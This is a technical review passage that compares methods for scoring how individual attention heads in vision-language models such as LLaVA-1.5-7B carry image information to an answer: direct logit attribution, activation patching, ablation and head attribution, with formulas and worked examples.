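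The kind of image can also affect which route the model uses. When asked where an object was, the model used the direct route for drawings of single shapes, but for photographs, about 90% of its answers followed the question's words. Differences between tasks therefore explain much, but not all, of the disagreement between Zhang and Kim and colleagues.

### Masks, averages and missing heads

Salazar and colleagues also tried attention knockout on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that Kim and colleagues studied most. Blocking the question's words from attending to the image in all layers lowered the model's accuracy at naming shapes from 100% to 24.5%, the same as with no image. Yet swapping vectors showed that the model names shapes by the direct route. Naming apparently requires the question's words to attend to an image, even though the answer doesn't depend on what information they pick up about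 the shape's identity.

The masks themselves may have caused the damage. Knockout shifts a head's attention from the image to the text, and early heads in LLaVA put a lot of attention on the image. Masking in every layer could distort the question so badly that the model can no longer use it to find the relevant part of the image. Alternatively, the question's words may carry the shape's location. Swapping vectors between the paired images would not reveal this, because the shape was in the same location in both.

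Kim and colleagues' experiment makes distortion look more likely. When only the role tokens and the final token had access to the photograph, the question's words received only averages, which carry no information about where the object is, yet the reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 98% of its logit. This is only indirect evidence, however, because the images and the number of active heads differed. Repeating the shapes experiment with all heads on and averages in place of masks would test this directly. Distortion could also explain part of the large drop Zhang found in the lowest layers.

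The number of layers Zhang blocked at once seems less important. Neo et al. showed that a nine-layer window can underestimate a route that runs through many layers, but Zhang found the same pattern with windows of up to 15 layers. When Salazar and colleagues blocked the last position's access to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, accuracy on shapes fell by only half a percentage point.

They attribute this small drop to rerouting through the question's words. Rerouting through the role tokens could also explain it, because Salazar and colleagues count these tokens as part of neither the question's words nor the last position. The role tokens could therefore still attend to the image in each knockout, and Kim and colleagues found much of the image information in these tokens. Salazar and colleagues mention this possibility for the block between the question's words and the last position.

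Kim and colleagues removed most of the heads before testing text positions, which could have biased their result in the opposite direction. They kept only enough heads to produce most of the answer. If those heads write mainly to the role tokens, cutting off the question's words will have little effect, whatever the removed heads do in the full model. The completeness test shows that many of the removed heads can also help produce the answer.

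Another experiment by Salazar and colleagues suggests that the question's words receive image information in a full model. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B random noise instead of a photograph, but inserted the question's vectors from a normal run. The model still identified the object in 82% of cases. The question's words therefore hold a copy of the image information that can be used to name objects, though the model mostly doesn't use it when it has the real image tokens. Kim and colleagues' claim that no significant information reaches the question is true of the information their reduced models use, but probably not of the information the full models store there.

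### How far the findings extend

Salazar and colleagues also found the direct route for naming in newer models, Qwen3-VL at 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and InternVL3.5-4B, which belong to later generations of two families that Kim and colleagues studied. But Salazar and colleagues worked with whole groups of tokens and left identifying individual heads to future work, and none of Kim and colleagues' ten models is newer than December 2024. It is therefore still unknown whether newer models also concentrate the transfer in middle and later heads, or use similar heads for similar objects.

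Results for other tasks could be quite different, especially for spatial questions, where head attribution would miss the heads that relay the answer from the question's words. Wrong answers are also unexplored. When a model names an object that isn't there, the photograph may contribute little to the word's logit, or even lower it, which would make the scale from 0 to 1 unstable or reverse it.

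## Other ways to score a head's effect on the logits

Head attribution needs 10,000 runs to score the heads for one photograph, and its coefficients describe models in which most heads have lost access to the image. Direct logit attribution needs one run of the intact model and measures a head's direct effect, the part of its contribution that reaches the answer's logit without passing through a later component. Activation patching takes about one run per head and measures the total effect, but it replaces a head's activation with the one from another input rather than with an average. Researchers have ranked the heads of vision-language models with variants of both methods, and the rankings often disagree.

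### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution splits the answer's logit into the same terms as the final vector at the last position, one for the starting vector and one for each head and feed-forward network. The only obstacle is the normalisation before the unembedding, which in LLaVA-1.5's language model divides the final vector by a scale $S$ and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If the experimenter keeps $S$ at its value from the actual run, the contribution of head $h$ in layer $\ell$ to the logit of word $y$ is

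$$\text{DLA}_y^{\ell,h} = \frac{1}{S}\,\big(\gamma \odot \text{output}^{\ell,h}\big)\cdot u_y$$

Here $\text{output}^{\ell,h}$ is the vector the head adds at the last position, $\gamma$ is the vector of learned weights, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $u_y$ is the word's column in the unembedding matrix. With $S$ fixed, every step is linear, so the contributions of all the components and the starting vector add up exactly to the logit.

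For example, suppose vectors have only three entries, a head writes (2, 0, −1), $S$ is 2 and the learned weights are all 1. If the column for "dog" is (3, 1, 1), the head adds (6 + 0 − 1)/2 = 2.5 to the logit of "dog". If the column for "cat" is (1, 4, 0), the head adds 1 to the logit of "cat".

This score covers everything the head writes, including what it copied from the text. To bring it closer to head attribution, an experimenter can keep only the image part of the head's output and subtract the average column $\bar u$, which matches the adjusted logit:

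$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{j \in \text{img}} a_{ij}\,\big(\gamma \odot v_j W_O\big)\cdot (u_y - \bar u)$$

where $i$ is the last position. Even this version counts content that an average photograph would also supply, which head attribution leaves out.

Direct logit attribution requires one ordinary run and one small multiplication per head. Because it doesn't intervene on the model, it creates no unnatural activations and triggers no self-repair. Unlike the regression, it can also be used to distinguish a redundant head that writes "dog" at the last position from a dormant backup head, whose direct effect in the normal run is about 0.

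The score isn't a prediction of what would happen without the head, though. Removing the head would change $S$, and later components might respond.

### What the direct effect leaves out

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) lists the ways a direct projection can give a head the wrong score. One is the normalisation. Later heads can also amplify or cancel what the head wrote, and later feed-forward networks can transform it. For example, a head might write "barks, has fur, on a lead", which a feed-forward network then turns into "dog". The head's direct contribution to "dog" would be close to 0, and no linear projection of its output could show its part in the answer.

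A head's score also depends on the token position where it writes. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kim and colleagues found that image information enters at the final colon but also at "A" and "IST", earlier pieces of the word "ASSISTANT". What a head writes at "A" can affect the answer only if a later head copies it to the last position, and direct logit attribution then credits only the later head.

These omissions mostly affect early heads, since more components follow them. One way to compensate is the tuned lens, which uses a linear map for each layer, trained to predict the model's final output from that layer's residual stream. Gema and colleagues used these maps to correct their scores for Gemma-3-27B. Two heads in layer 11 stood out after the correction, but most of the high scores stayed in layers 35 to 60. Each layer's map is the same for every input, so it can correct only for what later layers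 typically do, not for what they do with a particular photograph.

### From one word to a vocabulary

The logit lens uses the same projection but keeps the scores for all words instead of one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 to read the residual stream between layers. Applied to a single head, it produces word lists like those that Kim and colleagues report. It needs only one run to measure the head's direct effect on every word.

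A list from one input can be noisy, and it tends to fill up with variants of the same word. Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, address both problems with a standard algorithm for describing many signals with few ingredients. They collect a head's outputs on many inputs, and then:

1. Find the word whose unembedding vector matches the outputs best across all the inputs.
2. Use the words chosen so far to fit the outputs by least squares.
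3. Subtract the fit and repeat the search on what remains.

After the algorithm chooses "dog", the subtraction removes most of what "dogs" would have matched, so the next word usually adds something new. For one head in the language model Mistral-7B, the algorithm's first five words were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". The logit lens corresponds to one search step on one example.

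To score heads for a concept such as colour, Basile and colleagues fit each head's outputs using only colour words and calculate the share of variance the fit explains. They then test the top heads by reversing the sign of their outputs. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, doing this to 16 heads removed almost all colour words from image captions, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five raised the number of words for the chosen concept by more than 60%. Each test also included ten random sets of heads, with the same number in each layer as the chosen set. Kim and colleagues don't report this control for head attribution.

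*Head Pursuit*'s advantage over the logit lens depends on the task. On trivia questions, reversing the heads it selected in Mistral-7B harmed country-name answers more than other answers, while reversing the heads selected by the logit lens harmed both equally. The gap was smaller for toxic text. On one set of prompts, reversing 32 heads cut toxic replies to 66% of the original number with *Head Pursuit* and to 71% with the logit lens.

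A head can have a high share of explained variance and still contribute little to an answer. The share is relative to the head's own output, so a head with a very small output can score near 1 if that output concerns colour. The share is also unsigned, so a head that suppresses colour words can score as high as one that promotes them.

For vision-language models, Basile and colleagues also use different positions, averaging each head's output over the image tokens. Those tokens can't attend to the question, so the scores describe how heads process the image regardless of what the user asks. Head attribution measures only what text positions take from the image, so a head could rank first on one score and last on the other.

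### Where a head reads and what it writes

Logit-Contribution Scoring, the method of Gema and colleagues, combines attention-based scores, which measure where a head reads, with direct logit attribution, which measures what it writes. They designed it for long documents in which one short passage implies the answer without stating it. For example, the passage might place a character called Yuki next to a landmark, and the question might ask who has been to the landmark's city. A head can read the landmark's name and write "Yuki", so a score based on copied words would miss that head.

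They first calculate how much each source position $j$ contributes to the answer through the head:

$$\phi_j = a_{ij}\,(v_j W_O)\cdot u_y$$

This is direct logit attribution for one source position, without the normalisation. They argue that leaving the normalisation out amounts to roughly the same rescaling for every head at a given step. That holds for $S$, but the learned weights $\gamma$ differ from entry to entry and could change the order of the heads. Next they compare the relevant passage $T$ with the rest of the $N$ positions, scaled to the same length:

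$$\text{score} = \sum_{j \in T}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{|T|}{N-|T|}\sum_{j \notin T}\phi_j$$

In the paper's example, a passage of 12 tokens contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3. Twelve average tokens from outside the passage would contribute 0.23, so the head's score is the difference, about 4.5. Plain direct attribution would give the head 63, most of which comes from the other 2,988 tokens.

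The calculation needs one run per example and no interventions. To test the ranking, Gema and colleagues ablated the top heads by replacing their queries with an average, which makes a head's attention almost independent of the content. In Qwen3-8B, a text model, ablating 50 heads lowered the score for matching the correct answer from 0.401 to 0, while ablating 50 heads from the best of the older attention-based rankings lowered it only to 0.292. Recall of stored facts and simple arithmetic stayed near normal, so the drop wasn't due to general damage to the model.

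A more demanding comparison ranked heads by attention alone, still contrasting the passage with the rest. In Qwen3-8B, this ranking scored 0.148 after 50 ablations, much closer to 0. In Gemma-3-27B, it did better than Logit-Contribution Scoring, with a score of 0.118 after 20 ablations against 0.369. So part of the gain over older methods comes from comparing the right positions, and a head's output adds information in some models but not all.

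They haven't tried the method on images. An obvious adaptation would use the tokens on the main object as $T$, but Kim and colleagues found that some background tokens also have large coefficients. A head that reads "dog" from one of those background tokens would not get credit for it.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, studied images and measured reading and writing separately. They gave four models from the InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL families several photographs and a question about one of them, such as the one with a zebra. A "pointer" head puts more attention on the right photograph than on any other when the model processes the word "zebra". The best pointer head in each model did this for 87 to 92% of examples.

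To find "writer" heads, they trained a small network for each head to pick the right photograph from 1,200 candidates using the head's output. The network for the best head in each model was right 47 to 60% of the time. The median head reached 8 to 10%, about a hundred times the rate from guessing. Most heads therefore write something about the photograph, and "writer" heads differ from the others only in degree.

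Only 35 to 47 heads appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. Park and colleagues then ablated selected heads by setting their outputs to zero while the model read the end of the question. Ablating heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently. Ablating heads that were only pointers had a weaker effect, and the effect of ablating heads that were only writers was hard to distinguish from that of ablating random heads. Heads on both lists may also be stronger pointers than those on one list, which could explain some of the difference.

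The weak result for the writer-only heads shows the limit of the writer score, since a trained network can find information in a head's output that the model never uses. The score doesn't involve the unembedding or the answer's logit, so it measures neither the direct nor the total effect. It also takes much more work than the other scores that need no intervention, because each of the 1,152 heads needs its own trained network.

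### Activation patching

Activation patching begins with two inputs that lead to different answers, such as a photograph of a puppy and one of a goat. The experimenter runs the model on both and saves the activations from the puppy run, known as the clean run. In a second pass through the goat photograph, the corrupted run, the experimenter replaces one head's output with the saved one and lets the later layers respond. If $D$ is the logit of "puppy" minus the logit of "goat", the restoration score is

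$$r = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

If the logit difference is 6 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, a head that raises it from −4 to −1 restores 0.3 of the gap. The normalised logit π(x) has the same form, but uses the fully ablated model in place of the corrupted run.

Patching measures a head's total effect, because later components run normally after the replacement. It needs one run per head for each pair of inputs, plus the two original runs. Gema and colleagues estimate that this takes roughly a hundred times as long as computing their own score, which measures the direct effect. When they ran both methods on text-only inputs, the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B, though most of the top heads from each method were in the upper layers.

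Restoring a head in a corrupted run also differs from ablating it in a clean run. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, restoring one fully recovers it, but ablating one has no effect. If the model needs both heads, restoring one may have no effect, but ablating one destroys the answer. The attribution coefficient falls between these two measures, closer to restoring when the ablation ratio is high and closer to ablating when it is low.

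### Patching with pairs of images

The choice of corrupted image strongly affects the result. In *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) paired photographs that differ in one respect, such as the animal, the condition of an object or the expression on a face, and asked the model to choose between two answers. When they instead corrupted images with random noise, as an earlier study had done, patching the feed-forward networks of the BLIP model showed an effect only in the last layer. With paired photographs, patching also showed an effect in the middle layers.

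They also studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, where patching at "Assistant:" had the largest effect. This result, from a different intervention and a different kind of question, supports Kim and colleagues' finding that the role tokens carry much of the image information. The effect appeared at the correct option in earlier layers and at "Assistant:" in later ones, so when options are listed, the information may pass through both.

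Golovanevsky and colleagues call a head "universal" if its effect on the logit difference is at least two standard deviations above the average in every task. In LLaVA they list twelve such heads that matter only when the image changes, two only when the text changes, and seven in both cases. The seven reduce attention to a few image tokens that otherwise attract most of it, and spread it over the rest. From this they conclude that LLaVA's attention heads don't link words to objects, as some of BLIP's do. But they base this conclusion on the attention maps of those seven heads, and the twelve that respond only to the image would be a more natural place to look for such links.

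Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, tried to make the image pairs even more similar by editing a photograph. For a question such as "Is the object red?", a segmentation model finds the object and an image editor repaints it. They kept the examples where a model answered correctly on the original and wrongly on the edited version. When they patched whole layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention at the last token had its strongest effect in layer 16, and the feed-forward networks had theirs in layer 18.

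Patching each head individually would have taken too long, so they used a form of single-head ablation. They replaced a head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measured the change in the correct answer's probability. Positive heads are the ones whose removal lowers that probability most on questions the model gets right, and negative heads are the ones whose removal raises it most on questions the model gets wrong.

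| Change to LLaVA-1.5-7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.7% |
| Remove the top ten positive heads | 82.3% |
| Remove the top ten negative heads | 88.5% |
| Remove ten random heads | 84.6% |
| Strengthen positive heads and weaken negative ones | 89.5% |

The negative heads are the more interesting result, because head attribution's main experiments leave out wrong answers. Wang and colleagues found that the same few negative heads, all in the last three layers, interfere with questions about objects, attributes and relations. The adjustment also improved results on POPE, a separate test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, but only by about one percentage point.

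Replacing a head's output with the average of the other heads in its layer is an odd choice. Those heads may also contain information about the dog, so their average can still carry it. Each head also encodes its output in its own way and has its own output matrix to decode it. Passing the other heads' average through the replaced head's matrix doesn't produce the average of their decoded outputs, and may produce something the later layers have never received.

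Kim and colleagues, Golovanevsky and colleagues and Wang and colleagues all studied LLaVA-1.5-7B, so the heads they found can be compared directly. Kim and colleagues list ten heads for their three example photographs, all in layers 14 to 20. The twelve image-only universal heads are in the same range of layers, but the two lists have no head in common. Neither list shares a head with the eight positive heads that Wang and colleagues found for LLaVA. Layers 14 to 20 contain 224 heads, so two random lists of ten and twelve would share about half a head on average. The two lists therefore agree only on the range of layers. The scoring method isn't the only possible reason the lists differ, because the studies also used different questions, and three photographs give a poor picture of head attribution's full ranking.

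### Naming an object and finding it

Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026), in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, show how much difference the task alone can make. They asked LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B) and InternVL3.5-8B either to list the objects in a COCO photograph or to give the coordinates of a box around one. They also erased each object, filled the gap with plausible background, and kept only the objects that every model then failed to detect, to make sure the models used the object and not its surroundings. This left 2,248 objects in 1,720 photographs.

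In LLaVA-1.5-7B, they first replaced the object's image tokens, about 8% of the total, with an average over ImageNet photographs. The success rate fell from 58.1% to 19.4% for naming the object and from 35.3% to 5.9% for drawing its box. Replacing the same number of random tokens had little effect. Shuffling the tokens within the object left both rates unchanged in this model, so the box depends on which positions hold pieces of the object and not on how the pieces are arranged. In InternVL3.5-8B, however, the same shuffle lowered the success rate for boxes from 72.6% to 37.7%.

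Schaumlöffel and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, the framework behind activation patching, to measure how heads affect naming objects and drawing boxes around them. In each task, very few heads accounted for the effect, and they were in early to middle layers for LLaVA and middle to late layers for InternVL. The most important heads for the two tasks were mostly different, but drawing boxes still depended on the naming heads, which suggests that the model identifies an object before locating it.

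A sequence of this kind is hard to capture with any per-head score, because one head's contribution depends on another head. A coefficient from the question "What is the main object?" therefore also does not reliably indicate a head's importance for a box.

### Gradients instead of separate runs

Attribution patching estimates the result of every patch at once. The experimenter runs the model on both inputs and then makes one backward pass, which gives the gradient of the logit difference with respect to each head's output. For a head with output $o$, the estimated effect of moving from the clean to the corrupted value is

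$$\Delta D \approx (o_{\text{corrupt}} - o_{\text{clean}})\cdot \frac{\partial D}{\partial o}$$

with the gradient taken in the clean run. The estimate covers the total effect, because the gradient follows every route from the head to the answer. Two forward passes and one backward pass replace more than a thousand runs in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The approximation assumes that the model responds linearly between the two values. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues found two common failures when they examined it in language models in 2024. When a softmax is saturated, with nearly all its weight on one position, a small change does almost nothing, so the gradient is close to 0 even if the full change would make the head attend to a different position. The estimate can also fail when a head's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, because a small error in either can then hide a real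 effect. Their improved version, AtP\*, recomputes the softmax for changes to queries and keys, and blocks the gradient through one layer at a time to disrupt the cancellation.

The same approximation could reduce the computation needed for head attribution. An experimenter could ablate a random set of heads, make one backward pass and estimate the effect of switching each of the 1,024 heads on or off from that state. Averaging these estimates over many random sets would approximate the coefficients, perhaps with hundreds of passes instead of 10,000 runs. However, saturated attention would distort the estimates, and gradients predicted group ablations poorly in Shah and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50.

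### A head that only directs another

Suppose two heads are responsible for the answer "dog". The head in layer 14 locates the main object and writes its location at the last position as a vector with no component along the unembedding column for "dog". The head in layer 20 uses this location in its query, puts 0.99 of its attention on the dog and writes content that raises the logit of "dog" by 12, which is the image's whole effect on that logit.

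If the layer-14 head loses its access to the photograph, the layer-20 head no longer knows where to look. Its attention on the dog falls to 0.25, and it adds only 3 to the logit. If the layer-20 head loses its own access, nothing about the dog reaches the answer. In terms of π:

| | Layer-20 head on | Layer-20 head off |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-14 head on | 1 | 0 |
| Layer-14 head off | 0.25 | 0 |

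Direct logit attribution gives the layer-14 head a score of 0, because that head writes nothing towards "dog". It gives the layer-20 head all 12 logits, or 1 on the scale of π. Single-head ablation gives the layer-14 head a score of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and the layer-20 head a score of 1.

Head attribution at the usual ratio keeps each head on a quarter of the time. Reconnecting the layer-14 head raises π by 0.75 if the layer-20 head is on and has no effect otherwise, so its coefficient is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19. Reconnecting the layer-20 head raises π by 1 if the layer-14 head is on and by 0.25 otherwise, so its coefficient is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.44.

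The result of activation patching depends on the second photograph. If it shows a cat in the same place as the dog, the layer-14 head writes the same location in both runs, so patching it changes nothing. Patching the layer-20 head's output from the dog run restores "dog" completely. If the cat is elsewhere, patching the dog's location into the cat run makes the layer-20 head attend to background. The logit of "dog" hardly rises, but the logit of "cat" falls, so a score based on the difference between them attributes part of the restoration to the layer-14 head.

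A gradient estimate of the ablation fails for the reason Kramár and colleagues describe. When 0.99 of the attention is on the dog, the gradient estimate of how much removing the location would reduce this weight is only about 0.06, but the real reduction is 0.74.

| Method | Layer-14 head | Layer-20 head |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | 0 | 1 |
| Activation patching, cat in the same place | 0 | 1 |
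| Gradient estimate of single-head ablation | 0.06 | 1 |
| Single-head ablation | 0.75 | 1 |
| Head attribution, 75% ablated | 0.19 | 0.44 |

None of these numbers is a mistake in the arithmetic, and apart from the gradient estimate each is the exact value of what its method measures. The scores in the ablation row add up to 1.75, because the methods count the joint work of the two heads twice, and those in the head attribution row add up to 0.63. (Shapley values would be 0.375 and 0.625.)

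Comparing a head's direct effect with its ablation score or coefficient can show that the head acts through later components. A head with no direct effect but a clearly positive score or coefficient must act this way, as the layer-14 head does. Direct logit attribution adds only one run per photograph, so anyone who has already run head attribution could add this comparison with little extra computation.

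### Which question each method answers

The costs below are for one photograph, or one pair of inputs, in a model with 1,024 heads.

| Method | Question | Effect | Intervention | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | How much does the head itself add to the answer's logit in the normal run? | Direct | None | 1 run |
| Logit lens on a head | Which words does the head's output favour? | Direct | None | 1 run |
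| *Head Pursuit* | How much of the head's output, over many inputs, lies along words for a concept? | Neither | None | 1 run per input, then a fit for each head |
| Writer score | Can a trained network tell from the head's output which image is relevant? | Neither | None | 1 run per example, then training for each head |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | How much more does the head add to the answer from the relevant part of the input than from elsewhere? | Direct | None | 1 run |
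| Activation patching | How far does the head's activation from another input move the answer? | Total | One head at a time | About 1,000 runs |
| Attribution patching | Roughly how far would it move the answer? | Total, estimated | None | 2 runs and a backward pass |
| Single-head ablation | How much does the answer lose if only this head is cut off from the image? | Total | One head at a time | About 1,000 runs |
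| Head attribution | How much does reconnecting this head add, on average, when about three quarters of the others are cut off? | Total | Random groups of heads | 10,000 runs |
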